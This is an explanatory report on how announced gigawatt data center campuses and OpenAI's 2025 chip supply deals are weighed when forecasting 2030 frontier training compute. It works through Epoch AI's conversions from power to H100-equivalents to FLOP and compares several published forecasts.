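# How announced gigawatt data centers and chip supply deals are weighed in forecasts of 2030 training compute

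## What was announced in 2025 and why forecasters use it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took around 2e25 FLOP, or 2 followed by 25 zeros. Training compute for the largest models has grown four- to fivefold every year. More compute has so far tended to produce more capable models, so people who forecast AI progress want to know how large a single training run could get by 2030.

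Forecasters got a lot of new information in 2025. AI companies announced data center campuses (groups of nearby buildings under one operator) that would each draw at least a gigawatt of electricity, about as much as a million American homes. OpenAI also announced chip deals of six and ten gigawatts. Some of this capacity now exists, but much of it is still planned, and forecasters have to judge how much of that will be built.

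### What limits a training run

The size of a run is a product of four numbers:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × length of the run in seconds

FLOP/s is the number of operations a chip can perform each second. Utilization is the fraction of that peak rate that a training run achieves. It falls short of 100% partly because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is an example, with figures from an August 2024 analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Meta trained the model on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 72 days. An H100 peaks at about 1e15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic that Meta used, so at full speed the cluster would have performed about 1e26 operations. The run performed 3.8e25, which implies a utilization of about 38%.

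Of the four numbers, utilization and run length have little room to grow. Utilization has a ceiling and tends to fall as clusters grow. Runs have been getting about 20% longer each year, but Epoch AI thought it unlikely that any would exceed a year, because a developer in the middle of a very long run cannot adopt better training methods as they appear. Most further growth therefore has to come from faster chips and from using more of them together. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, and attributes this to both more and better chips.

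### Gigawatts and H100-equivalents

Companies announce the size of data centers in gigawatts because more chips need more electricity. Fortune (2025) explained the unit as shorthand for how much electricity a facility can draw, and therefore how much computing it can deliver. An H100 chip draws 700 watts by itself, but Epoch AI put the figure at about 1,700 watts including the rest of the server, the networking and the cooling.

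A data center's power can mean either IT power, which is what the servers, storage and networking can use, or facility power, which is the electrical capacity of the whole site, including cooling and other overheads. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness, or PUE. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to its database of AI data centers, uses the ratio at peak load. It assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other operators, unless there is evidence for another value. The PUE that companies publish is usually an annual average, which is lower because cooling uses the most power on hot days. OpenAI and its chip suppliers didn't say which kind of power their 2025 figures referred to. If a ten-gigawatt figure means facility power, a PUE of 1.3 leaves about 7.7 gigawatts for the computers, over two gigawatts less than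 if it means IT power.

Because chips differ so much, Epoch AI measures a site's computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides the site's peak 8-bit operations per second by 1.979e15, the rate of one H100. For OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI recorded 206 megawatts of IT power, 288 megawatts of facility power and about 255,000 H100e for 24 March 2026. That is roughly 1,130 watts of facility power per H100e, a third less than an actual H100 needs, because the chips at Abilene are newer.

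The 8-bit convention matters when comparing older documents with newer ones, because in 2024 Epoch AI counted companies' chip stocks at 16-bit precision. For some chips, the two conventions give very different results. Epoch AI put a planned cluster of 100,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at about 66,000 H100e at 16-bit precision and 33,000 at 8-bit.

### The estimate from before the announcements

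Epoch AI's August 2024 analysis is the usual starting point for forecasts of 2030. It found that training runs of about 2e29 FLOP would likely be feasible by the end of the decade. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, and about the level that growth of fourfold a year would reach. The analysis assessed what is technically possible and mostly did not address whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

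The analysis estimated how large a training run each of four possible bottlenecks would allow on its own, with ranges given as 80% confidence intervals. Chip manufacturing would allow 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP, and the supply of training data 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP. The time that signals need to pass through a model, layer by layer, would limit a run to between 3e30 and 1e32 FLOP. Power was likely to be the first limit reached. A single campus of 1 to 5 gigawatts would support a run of 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP, while a developer who spread one run across many sites might secure 2 to 45 gigawatts and reach 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP.

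The evidence for campuses of that size was thin in 2024. Epoch AI's low-end example was Amazon's contract for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which two utilities were then trying to cap at 300. Its high-end evidence came from press reports, chiefly one that Microsoft and OpenAI were tentatively planning a campus called Stargate for 2028, which might need as much as 5 gigawatts by 2030. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility company, had said that sites for one gigawatt existed but that a site for five would be hard to find. Even 5 gigawatts reached 2e29 FLOP only if the run lasted more than 300 days; a 100-day run, closer to the practice of the time, came to about 7e28. Epoch AI also thought the best-supplied company could pool about 8 gigawatts across several sites, so the headline estimate did not depend on one giant campus. But a forecaster who doubted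 the press reports in 2024 had good reason to make a lower estimate.

### What 2025 added

In 2025, companies announced the names, locations and partners of campuses of this size. Stargate came back in January as a new company with SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the investment firm MGX as its first funders, and with Microsoft reduced to a technology partner. Meta announced Prometheus in Ohio and Hyperion in Louisiana. Amazon was building Project Rainier, centered on a site in Indiana, for the AI company Anthropic, and Elon Musk's xAI was building Colossus 2 in Memphis. In the autumn, OpenAI announced three chip supply deals, with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Companies state the size of such deals by the power the chips will draw.

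| Announcement | Date | Headline size | Stated completion date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate | 21 January 2025 | 10 GW | None for the capacity; spending over four years |
| Prometheus | 14 July 2025 | More than 1 GW | Online in 2026 |
| Hyperion | 14 July 2025 | Up to 5 GW | 2 GW by 2030; none for the rest |
| Rainier, Indiana site | Late 2024; size reported in 2025 | 2.2 GW | None |
| Colossus 2 | By September 2025 | 1 GW | None for the full site |
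| OpenAI and Nvidia | 22 September 2025 | At least 10 GW | None; first GW in second half of 2026 |
| OpenAI and AMD | 6 October 2025 | 6 GW | None; first GW to begin in second half of 2026 |
| OpenAI and Broadcom | 13 October 2025 | 10 GW | End of 2029 |

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) promised $500 billion of investment over four years and gave no figure in gigawatts. The ten-gigawatt figure comes from September, when OpenAI (2025) wrote of a "10-gigawatt commitment" made in January and said it expected to secure all of it by the end of 2025. Securing it meant lining up sites and money. OpenAI gave no date by which the ten gigawatts of chips would be running.

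Hyperion's headline capacity is also larger than the capacity Meta has promised by a set date. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that it could scale to 5 gigawatts "over several years", while a spokesperson gave the plan as 2 gigawatts by 2030, according to ETCentric's *Meta Power Play Includes Data Centers of Up to 5 Gigawatts*. The reported size of Rainier's Indiana site, 30 buildings drawing up to 2.2 gigawatts, comes from a New York Times report relayed by Sherwood News. Amazon described the project by its chip count, nearly half a million. For comparison, xAI's first Colossus drew about 300 megawatts. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) called it the largest fully operational single cluster outside Google.

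The sizes in the table add up to about 45 gigawatts. In 2024, Epoch AI's central projection was that all AI data centers in the United States would total 30 gigawatts in 2030. The announced total is higher partly because the projection was too low and partly because the 45 gigawatts can't be taken at face value.

### How binding an announcement is

Announced deals and projects vary widely in how firm they are. The weakest form of commitment in the table is a letter of intent, which records what two parties hope to agree and normally leaves both free to withdraw. Nvidia's ten gigawatts were covered only by a letter of intent when OpenAI (2025) announced them, with the details still to be settled "in the coming weeks". OpenAI (2025) disclosed that Broadcom's ten gigawatts were covered by a term sheet, an outline of terms that usually comes before a full contract.

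Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI progressively, as each gigawatt went into service. Because the investment is conditional on deployment, it can help pay for later gigawatts but is poor evidence that the first will be completed. AMD's arrangement, which OpenAI (2025) called a "definitive agreement", was firmer, though the AMD shares that OpenAI stands to receive also depend on milestones.

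A company that leases a building owes rent on that particular building. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, reported that Meta used leased buildings alongside its own for Prometheus. Large outside investors also have their own reasons to see a site finished. At Hyperion, the investment firm Blue Owl committed most of the money in a joint venture with Meta, according to Fortune (2026).

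A cloud contract commits a customer to pay for computing that another company must provide. The largest of 2025 was OpenAI's agreement with Oracle for up to 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, worth more than $300 billion over five years. The 4.5 gigawatts is a maximum, and Oracle still had to find the land, electricity and chips.

Forecasters value permits because they tie planned capacity to an address and describe the equipment, although a permit doesn't oblige anyone to build. An American data center normally needs an air quality permit for its backup diesel generators, and the application lists their number and size. Epoch AI counts permits among its most reliable sources on future plans but warns that plans change. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives an example from Texas, where the developer Crusoe cut its Goodnight site from seven planned buildings to as few as three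 or four.

Ordered equipment is stronger evidence still, since the buyer has usually put money down and the delivery time directly affects when the site can open. Electrical transformers can take up to two years to arrive, so a site that has not ordered them is unlikely to be running next year, whatever its owner has announced.

Construction that anyone can see is the best evidence. Chips at this density need large cooling units, usually outside the building, and Epoch AI counts the units and their fans in satellite images to estimate IT power. By its own analysis, these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Visible construction can still stop, as it did in January 2025, when Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin after satellite images already showed the site.

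### Why the total needs more than a discount

Announcements backed by permits and construction are among the most direct evidence of how much capacity will exist in the next two or three years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that the sites it tracked took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of facility power. Most of the capacity that will run in 2027 therefore had to be under way by 2025 or 2026, and a search of permits and satellite images should find much of it. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected five sites to pass one gigawatt during 2026, so reaching the bottom of its earlier range of 1 to 5 gigawatts now depended on construction schedules.

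Compute in 2030 is harder to forecast than in earlier years because a campus that opens then might not break ground until 2028, and Epoch AI's database lists planned sites only once construction has started. For the last years of the decade, forecasters have mostly weaker evidence, such as letters of intent, term sheets and figures that begin with "up to".

The announced 45 gigawatts certainly includes some overstatement. Forecasters could subtract a percentage to correct for that, but they still wouldn't know when the capacity will be running. Companies quote the final size of a campus and often leave out the intermediate stages. When the five new Stargate sites were announced in September 2025, Data Center Frontier's *Scaling Stargate* (2025) noted that the partners had published no dates for switching on individual sites.

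But the total also counts some capacity more than once. In late October 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) put OpenAI's announced plans at 33 gigawatts. That matches the 26 gigawatts in the three chip deals plus the nearly 7 gigawatts of Stargate sites that OpenAI had listed by then, and at least some of those chips will presumably be installed at those sites.

The table leaves out a good deal. It has no row for Google, which probably owned more AI computing capacity than any other company in 2024. It also has no row for Fairwater, a campus that Epoch AI expected to need 3.3 gigawatts, more than any other single site it knew of in late 2025. Amazon has announced another 2.4 gigawatts in northern Indiana, on top of its earlier investment there. Companies barely announce some sites. Epoch AI found new Amazon and Microsoft data centers in Ohio while looking at satellite images for Meta's Prometheus.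 As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%.

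## Converting gigawatts into training FLOP

A figure in gigawatts becomes a number of operations in three steps:

IT power = facility power ÷ PUE

H100e = IT power in megawatts × H100e per megawatt

training FLOP = H100e × peak FLOP/s per H100e × utilization × run length in seconds

The first step is unnecessary if a company has already stated its IT power. Suppose also that a single training run uses every chip on the site, which is the most a campus could provide.

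### A worked example: Abilene

The developers of OpenAI's well-documented Abilene campus planned for 1.2 gigawatts of facility power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives 824 megawatts of IT power and 1.019 million H100e on 1 November 2026, spread over eight buildings of 103 megawatts each. Epoch AI inferred the opening date of the last two buildings from how long the earlier ones took. Dividing facility power by IT power gives a PUE of about 1.45, close to Epoch AI's default of 1.4 for sites like this.

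The rest is multiplication:

1.019 million H100e × 1e15 FLOP/s × 0.35 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.1e27 FLOP

The 1e15 is the dense 16-bit rate of one H100, which excludes the doubling that chipmakers advertise for sparsity, a shortcut that most training can't use. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and the American power industry's research institute, EPRI, gives 30–40% utilization as typical of large runs, and the 35% is the middle of that range. The run length is 100 days, about as long as GPT-4's training reportedly took. The result is roughly 150 times GPT-4's training compute and about one sixty-fifth of the 2e29 FLOP that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030.

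IT power and facility power are also easy to confuse at Abilene. In April 2026 Oracle, which owns the chips there, posted that 200 megawatts were operational. Epoch AI's *Changelog* treats this as IT power and puts the facility power at about 300 megawatts. In September an Oracle executive told investors that 618 megawatts had reached the customer, or 75% of the total. Dividing 618 by the announced 1,200 megawatts would wrongly suggest that the campus was only half finished.

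### Why Hyperion gets more from each megawatt

Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects 1,632 megawatts of IT power and 4.143 million H100e at Meta's Louisiana site in early 2028. Nothing is running there yet. With the same rate, utilization and run length as for Abilene, Hyperion could perform about 1.25e28 operations, four times Abilene's total with twice the IT power.

The difference comes from the number of H100e per megawatt, which depends on the chips. Abilene has Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300. For Hyperion, Epoch AI assumes the next generation, Rubin.

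| Site | IT power | H100e | H100e per MW | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any site with H100s | – | – | about 690 | H100 |
| New Carlisle, late 2026 | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 | Trainium2 |
| New Carlisle, addition planned for 2028 | 888 MW | 928,000 | 1,050 | Trainium3 (assumed) |
| Abilene, late 2026 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 | B200 and B300 |
| Hyperion, early 2028 | 1,632 MW | 4,143,000 | 2,540 | Rubin (assumed) |

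The H100 row is based on the 10.2 kilowatts that a server with eight H100s can draw, plus the 14% that Epoch AI adds for other IT equipment. Three other large sites, Colossus 2, Prometheus and Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Atlanta, have ratios close to Abilene's, at 1,140 to 1,210 H100e per megawatt, calculated from Epoch AI's late-2026 totals.

New Carlisle, the Indiana site at the center of Project Rainier, has a quarter more IT power than Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity, because Amazon filled it with its own Trainium2 chips. A 100-day run there would reach about 2.5e27 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* credited the site with 300,000 H100e in October 2025, when the head of Amazon's cloud business said about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. That is about 0.6 H100e per chip.

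Google's sites are harder to convert because they run mostly on Google's own chips, called TPUs, and outsiders often have to guess which version. EPRI put the sixth version at 67% more operations per watt than the TPU v5e, which came out about a year earlier. A wrong guess could shift the estimate for a whole campus by two thirds.

For sites that don't exist yet, the assumed chip depends on the expected opening date. Globaia (2026) hosts a copy of Epoch AI's dataset from early September, which includes a Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, with ten planned buildings of 140 megawatts each. The fifth building, due in March 2028, counts for about 359,000 H100e. The sixth, due four weeks later, counts for 556,000, presumably because Epoch AI expects a newer chip by then. A building that opens late can therefore be credited with more compute than one that opens on time. Delays still lower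 the compute forecast for any given year, but by less than one would estimate from the missing megawatts alone.

How much power each new chip will need is also uncertain. Epoch AI's Hyperion projection implies about 29,000 Rubin chips per 100 megawatts of IT power. Nvidia advertises 40,000 per 100 megawatts in its design for large sites, which would mean around 3,540 H100e per megawatt, 40% more than Epoch AI assumes. Nvidia doesn't specify whether its 100 megawatts means IT or facility power, and the gap is wider if it means facility power. A vendor's design figure is probably the best case, so Epoch AI's lower number seems safer, but it may turn out too low.

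The estimate for Hyperion has changed even though no chips have been installed there. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected the site to have about 5 million H100e. The September copy of the dataset has 4.25 million, and the current figure is 4.14 million.

### 8-bit and 16-bit training

Chips calculate faster with less precise numbers, which are stored in fewer bits. Both the H100 and the Blackwell chips at Abilene perform twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. Epoch AI counts H100e by 8-bit speed, but because the ratio is the same for both chips, 1e15 FLOP/s per H100e is correct for a 16-bit run at Abilene.

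The 1.25e28 FLOP estimate above is too high for a 16-bit training run at Hyperion. Nvidia lists the Rubin chip at 17.5e15 dense FLOP/s in 8-bit training and only 4e15 in 16-bit, a ratio of more than four to one. Each of Hyperion's H100e therefore delivers about 0.45e15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, and the 100-day run comes to 5.7e27 FLOP, less than half the estimate. At 8-bit precision and the same 35% utilization, the run comes to 2.5e28 FLOP. The equivalent 8-bit run at Abilene would be 6.1e27 FLOP.

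This changes the comparison between the two sites a good deal. Counted at 16-bit precision, Hyperion would have the equivalent of about 1,160 H100s per megawatt, slightly fewer than Abilene's 1,240. On Epoch AI's power assumptions, then, the whole advantage of a Rubin megawatt over a Blackwell megawatt depends on training in short number formats. (With Nvidia's denser packing, Rubin would keep a lead of about 30% at 16 bits.)

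In August 2025, EPRI wrote that most recent models had been trained with 16-bit numbers, but that a switch to 8-bit was likely soon. DeepSeek and Nvidia had already trained models at least partly in 8-bit. Epoch AI now believes that most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers, though developers rarely publish such details. Epoch AI's view favors the higher figures for Hyperion.

The full doubling is not guaranteed. EPRI warned that utilization may be lower in 8-bit and that the less precise arithmetic may make training less effective. Training compute counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, so a developer who switches to 8-bit can report twice the FLOP without improving the model as much as doubling 16-bit FLOP would. The 1.25e28 figure for Hyperion is best understood as a cautious estimate for an 8-bit run, since it implies utilization of about 18% of the 8-bit peak.

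Nvidia also lists a 4-bit training speed of 35e15 FLOP/s per Rubin chip. If developers learn to train large models mostly in 4-bit, the possible FLOP per megawatt doubles again, but an H100e count based on 8-bit speed would not include that gain.

### Utilization and run length

Utilization matters less than the choice of chip or number format. Raising utilization from 30% to 40% increases total training FLOP by a third, and EPRI found no clear trend in utilization.

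Run length has a wider plausible range, and extending a run requires no additional power capacity. GPT-4 trained for 90 to 100 days, and Grok 3, xAI's model from early 2025, for perhaps 120. Falcon-180B had the longest disclosed run among recent large models, at about 180 days. Epoch AI found that training times for the largest language models had grown by 1.4 times a year since 2020. It also estimated that runs stop making economic sense at about nine months (90% confidence interval: 6.1 to 14.2 months) because chips and algorithms keep improving. If the trend continued, runs would reach nine months around May 2027.

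EPRI expected growth in the length of training runs to slow sooner, to between 10% and 20% a year, because companies feel pressure to release models often. At 15% growth, runs would last about 200 days in 2030. Most developers would probably rather have a new model every few months than one very large model a year, so 200 days seems a more sensible central assumption than nine months. Assuming 200 days doubles every figure above that was calculated for a 100-day run.

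### How Epoch AI measures IT power

All of these calculations start from an estimate of IT power. When Epoch AI knows how many chips a site has, it multiplies that number by the server power per chip and adds the 14% for other equipment. It considers this the more reliable method, but companies seldom disclose their chip counts.

More often, Epoch AI works from the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, so a site's cooling capacity indicates how much computing it can support. An analyst counts the cooling units and fans in satellite images, identifies the type of unit, and measures its size. Epoch AI's statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts these into a cooling capacity in megawatts. Some of the heat comes from lighting and power supplies, so Epoch AI divides by an overhead factor to get IT power.

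At a Google building in Omaha, for example, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimated their capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which is about 212 megawatts by the industry's standard conversion.

Few sites allow such a direct check. According to the manufacturers' specifications, a unit's true cooling capacity could be half or double what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. In practice the errors have been smaller. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, such as one based on a chip count, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of it. Epoch AI states its error as a factor of 1.4, so the true figure for a site listed at 1,000 megawatts has a four-in-five chance of being between about 710 and 1,400 megawatts.

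The method can also fail outright. Epoch AI at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic amount for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings, including those at New Carlisle, have no obvious cooling units outside, so Epoch AI has to rely on permits, chip data and press reports. For Abilene, by contrast, Epoch AI had six sources, with figures ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts of facility power per building, and settled on 147.

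The factor of 1.4 covers only IT power. To convert IT power to H100e, Epoch AI usually has to infer which chips a site uses from what its owner was buying one quarter earlier. The table above shows that getting the chip wrong by one generation can matter more than the error in the power. Errors in measuring individual sites should partly cancel out when a forecaster adds up many sites, but an error about how much power Rubin needs would not, because it affects every site where Epoch AI expects Rubin.

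The sites in Epoch AI's database typically draw an average of 60–80% of their power capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. A forecaster who treated metered consumption as capacity would therefore underestimate the number of chips.

### How many gigawatts 2e29 FLOP would take

The same formula also gives the power needed for a training run of a given size. On the assumptions first used for Hyperion (1e15 FLOP/s per H100e, 35% utilization and 100 days), a run of 2e29 FLOP would need 16 Hyperions, or 26 gigawatts of IT power. Lengthening the run to 200 days halves that to 13 gigawatts, and also getting the full 8-bit rate lowers it to 6.6. With the newer chips that Epoch AI seems to expect at Shackelford from April 2028, about 4.2 gigawatts would be enough.

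The table below varies all the assumptions together.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100e per MW of IT power | 3,970 | 2,540 | 2,540 |
| Peak FLOP/s per H100e | 1.98e15 | 1.98e15 | 1e15 |
| Utilization | 40% | 35% | 30% |
| Run length | 260 days | 200 days | 120 days |
| H100e needed | 11 million | 17 million | 64 million |
| IT power needed | 2.8 GW | 6.6 GW | 25 GW |
| PUE | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
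| **Facility power needed** | **3.4 GW** | **8.6 GW** | **35 GW** |

The low and high cases each require every assumption to push the estimate in the same direction, so neither is very likely. The middle case requires the capacity of about four Hyperion data centers, or sixteen the size of Abilene.

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the same run would need 6 gigawatts. It multiplied the 27 megawatts used to train Llama 3.1 405B by 5,000 to account for the larger run, then divided by 24 because it expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit training to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. The middle case is over 40% higher because it assumes a slightly shorter run, slightly lower utilization and about a sixth less computing per megawatt of facility power.

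EPRI and Epoch AI project that the largest training run in 2030 will use 4 to 16 gigawatts, based on growth in the power that training runs use. The middle case falls well inside this range and the low case just below it. The range covers runs with different amounts of compute, because it allows training compute to grow by anywhere from 3.6 to 4.9 times a year. Over five years, that difference alone changes the FLOP total almost fivefold. A 16-gigawatt run might therefore reach 2e29 FLOP or go well beyond it, depending on its efficiency.

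The high case lies far above the range mainly because it assumes a short run and slower arithmetic. With a 200-day run and the full 8-bit rate, its 35 gigawatts would fall to about 11. EPRI assumed that hardware would become 33–52% more efficient each year, or about four to eight times as efficient over five years. The top figure includes a switch to 8-bit. Epoch AI projects that a megawatt of Rubin chips will do about 7 times as much computation in 8-bit as a megawatt of H100s does in 16-bit, but only 1.7 times as much if the Rubin chips also run in 16-bit. If developers can't make good use of 8-bit training, even the lower of EPRI's two efficiency assumptions would be too optimistic for Rubin, and 2e29 FLOP would probably take more than 16 gigawatts.

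## How published forecasts have used the announcements

A training run of 2e29 FLOP would need between 3.4 and 35 gigawatts of facility power, and forecasters have to judge whether any company will have that much for one run by 2030. Most published forecasts extend past growth to 2030 and then compare the result with the announcements. Epoch AI's database lists sites individually and leaves out any planned site where construction hasn't started. A few forecasters start from what AI companies can afford and how soon each generation of chips arrives in bulk. None of these approaches adds up the headline figures, which total 45 gigawatts.

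### Extending past growth

Konstantin Pilz and colleagues published *Trends in AI Supercomputers* in April 2025, before most of that year's announcements. They fitted growth rates to 57 systems that had ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened. Each year, the number of chips in such systems grew 1.6-fold, their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold and their power needs doubled. If these rates continued from xAI's first Colossus, a machine in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, run at 2e22 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power. In 200 days at 35% utilization, it would perform about 1.2e29 FLOP.

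Pilz and colleagues then used the announcements to check the cost. They compared the $200 billion of hardware with Microsoft's plan to spend $80 billion in 2025, Amazon's plan to spend more than $100 billion, and the $500 billion that OpenAI had promised for Stargate, and found it compatible. Buildings would add about $90 billion, bringing the cost of a single machine to $290 billion. Pilz and colleagues took the $500 billion at face value, although that one machine would use up well over half of it.

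The announcements didn't resolve their doubts about power. They thought a 2-gigawatt system in 2028 was likely feasible, but expected a 9-gigawatt system to face severe problems with permits and equipment. They knew that several companies had announced multi-gigawatt data centers, but pointed out that no known industrial facility used that much electricity. Stargate therefore made them more confident about funding, but they kept the 2030 figures they had projected from the trend.

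Their trend has already proved too slow. It projected 600 megawatts and the equivalent of 500,000 H100s for June 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 reached 946 megawatts of IT power that month, or the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s at the site's ratio of computing capacity to power. Part of the gap arises because the trend includes government machines, which grew more slowly than companies' machines. A forecast based on xAI's announcement of a one-gigawatt site would have been closer.

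In August 2025, Epoch AI and EPRI estimated growth in power demand indirectly, by dividing the growth of training compute by the gains that reduce the power a run needs. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year while chips become 40% more efficient and runs get 15% longer, power has to grow by a factor of 4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15), or about 2.8. Their full range for power growth was 2.2 to 2.9 times a year, compared with 2.2 in the past, which leads to their forecast of 4 to 16 gigawatts for the largest run in 2030. The upper end applies if developers can't make runs much longer and build bigger clusters instead.

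Epoch AI wrote that the lower end of the range, 4 gigawatts, was consistent with plans that companies had already announced. Those plans make 4 gigawatts easier to believe but add little support for the upper end, 16 gigawatts. The two organizations did not model in detail whether anyone could supply the power, and they warned that the upper end in particular might not be feasible. They applied no discount to the announced plans and would presumably have published the same range without them.

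*AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned and Epoch AI published in September 2025, relies more heavily on the announcements. Epoch AI assumed that recent growth would continue unless there was an obvious reason for it to stop, and so projected that the largest training run in 2030 would use 1e29 FLOP and draw about 10 gigawatts. It described the next generation of clusters as "already priced in" and argued that companies' spending plans supported continued growth until at least 2028. It expected the largest runs to draw at least multiple gigawatts, "matching planned cluster build-outs".

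For 2029 and 2030, the argument rests on AI developers' revenue, which had been growing two- to threefold a year. At that pace it would reach hundreds of billions of dollars, enough to justify the investment. So the announcements raise confidence in the first three years of the forecast much more than in the last two. They also didn't raise the 2030 figure, which is half the 2e29 FLOP that Epoch AI had thought feasible in 2024. However, the newer figure is a projection of the trend, while the 2024 figure is an estimate of what physical limits would allow.

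Epoch AI estimated that a frontier training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity while it was under way. It expected that capacity to grow 2.3-fold a year and the largest run to grow a thousandfold by 2030. If runs stay the same length, the largest would then occupy nearly 40% of the world's AI chips. Doubling its length would reduce that to about 20%, which is still a lot for one model from one company. For a run to reach 1e29 FLOP without taking such a large share, total capacity would have to grow faster than 2.3-fold a year. Whether it does will depend on how much of the announced capacity companies build.

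The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), uses the announcements as evidence of what developers believe. Its executive summary describes hundreds of billions of dollars in announced data center investment as a bet that computing power will remain important. It also says that AI progress could slow by 2030, for example because of limits on data or energy, or could continue at its current rate or accelerate. Announcements used this way don't need to be discounted for the chance that a data center is never finished, because the company may still have been sincere when it made the bet.

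### Counting sites

Epoch AI's database uses announcements mostly to identify sites to investigate. A planned site is added only if it is under construction and has a significant chance of being completed. In effect, this discounts an announcement entirely or not at all. A campus that qualifies counts at its full planned size, but the 26 gigawatts in OpenAI's three supply deals aren't counted until the chips can be tied to a particular site. Epoch AI discloses the rule and its main consequence, which is that most of the database's future coverage extends only two or three years ahead.

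When Epoch AI launched the database in November 2025, it wrote that the largest training run in two years' time could use around 2.5 million H100e. Under the assumptions first used for Abilene, that is about 7.6e27 FLOP in 100 days. Epoch AI got the 2.5 million figure by extending the growth of past training runs, not by adding up sites, though the sites suggested it was achievable. At the time, Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to be complete by September 2027 with about 5 million H100e, twice what the run would need.

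By June 2026 that margin had disappeared. Epoch AI now expected no site to have much more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected the Goodnight site in Texas to reach 2 million H100e in October 2027, and a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, owned by the developer QTS, to reach 3.5 million in mid-November. It listed no AI company as the user of the Cedar Rapids campus. A training run on 2.5 million H100e in November 2027 would therefore need most of a new campus or several older ones linked together.

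Fairwater also shows that a site can fall behind schedule after passing Epoch AI's test. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 gigawatts by late 2027. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projected 2.263 gigawatts by the second quarter of 2028, a delay of roughly half a year. Most of the apparent cut in capacity comes from reporting IT power instead of facility power, since 3.3 gigawatts of facility power is about 2.4 gigawatts of IT power at a PUE of 1.4.

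The database's totals are hard to use as a trend because Epoch AI keeps finding more sites. The 13 sites in the database at launch had about 2.5 million H100e, around 15% of the world's stock. By the end of March 2026, the total had reached 5.2 million, or 26% of a stock of about 20 million. If coverage had stayed at 15%, the total would have been about 3 million, so most of the increase came from wider coverage. By September, the database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

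Epoch AI avoids this problem by tracking the record for a single site, since it has looked hardest for the largest sites. In June 2026 it found that the record for computing capacity had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. In September it found that the record for IT power had doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year.

Neither finding is very precise. The power trend is based on six records set in two years, and two of those were increases on New Carlisle's own previous record. When Epoch AI varied the dates and sizes within their likely errors, the estimated growth in power ranged from 1.5-fold to 2.9-fold a year. A similar test for computing capacity gave 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold.

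Epoch AI ended both charts in spring 2028 and made no forecast for 2030. The table continues Epoch AI's power trend from Colossus 2 and compares it with the extrapolation by Pilz and colleagues and with the largest site that Epoch AI expects to be running. The first column of figures shows power for the whole system, including cooling, and the other two show IT power.

| June | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Doubling every ten months | Largest site in Epoch AI's database |
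|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.6 GW | 0.95 GW | 0.95 GW (Colossus 2) |
| 2027 | 1 GW | 2.2 GW | 1.5 GW (Colossus 2) |
| 2028 | 2 GW | 5 GW | 2.3 GW (Fairwater, Wisconsin) |
| 2029 | 5 GW | 12 GW | No larger site listed |
| 2030 | 9 GW | 26 GW | No larger site listed |

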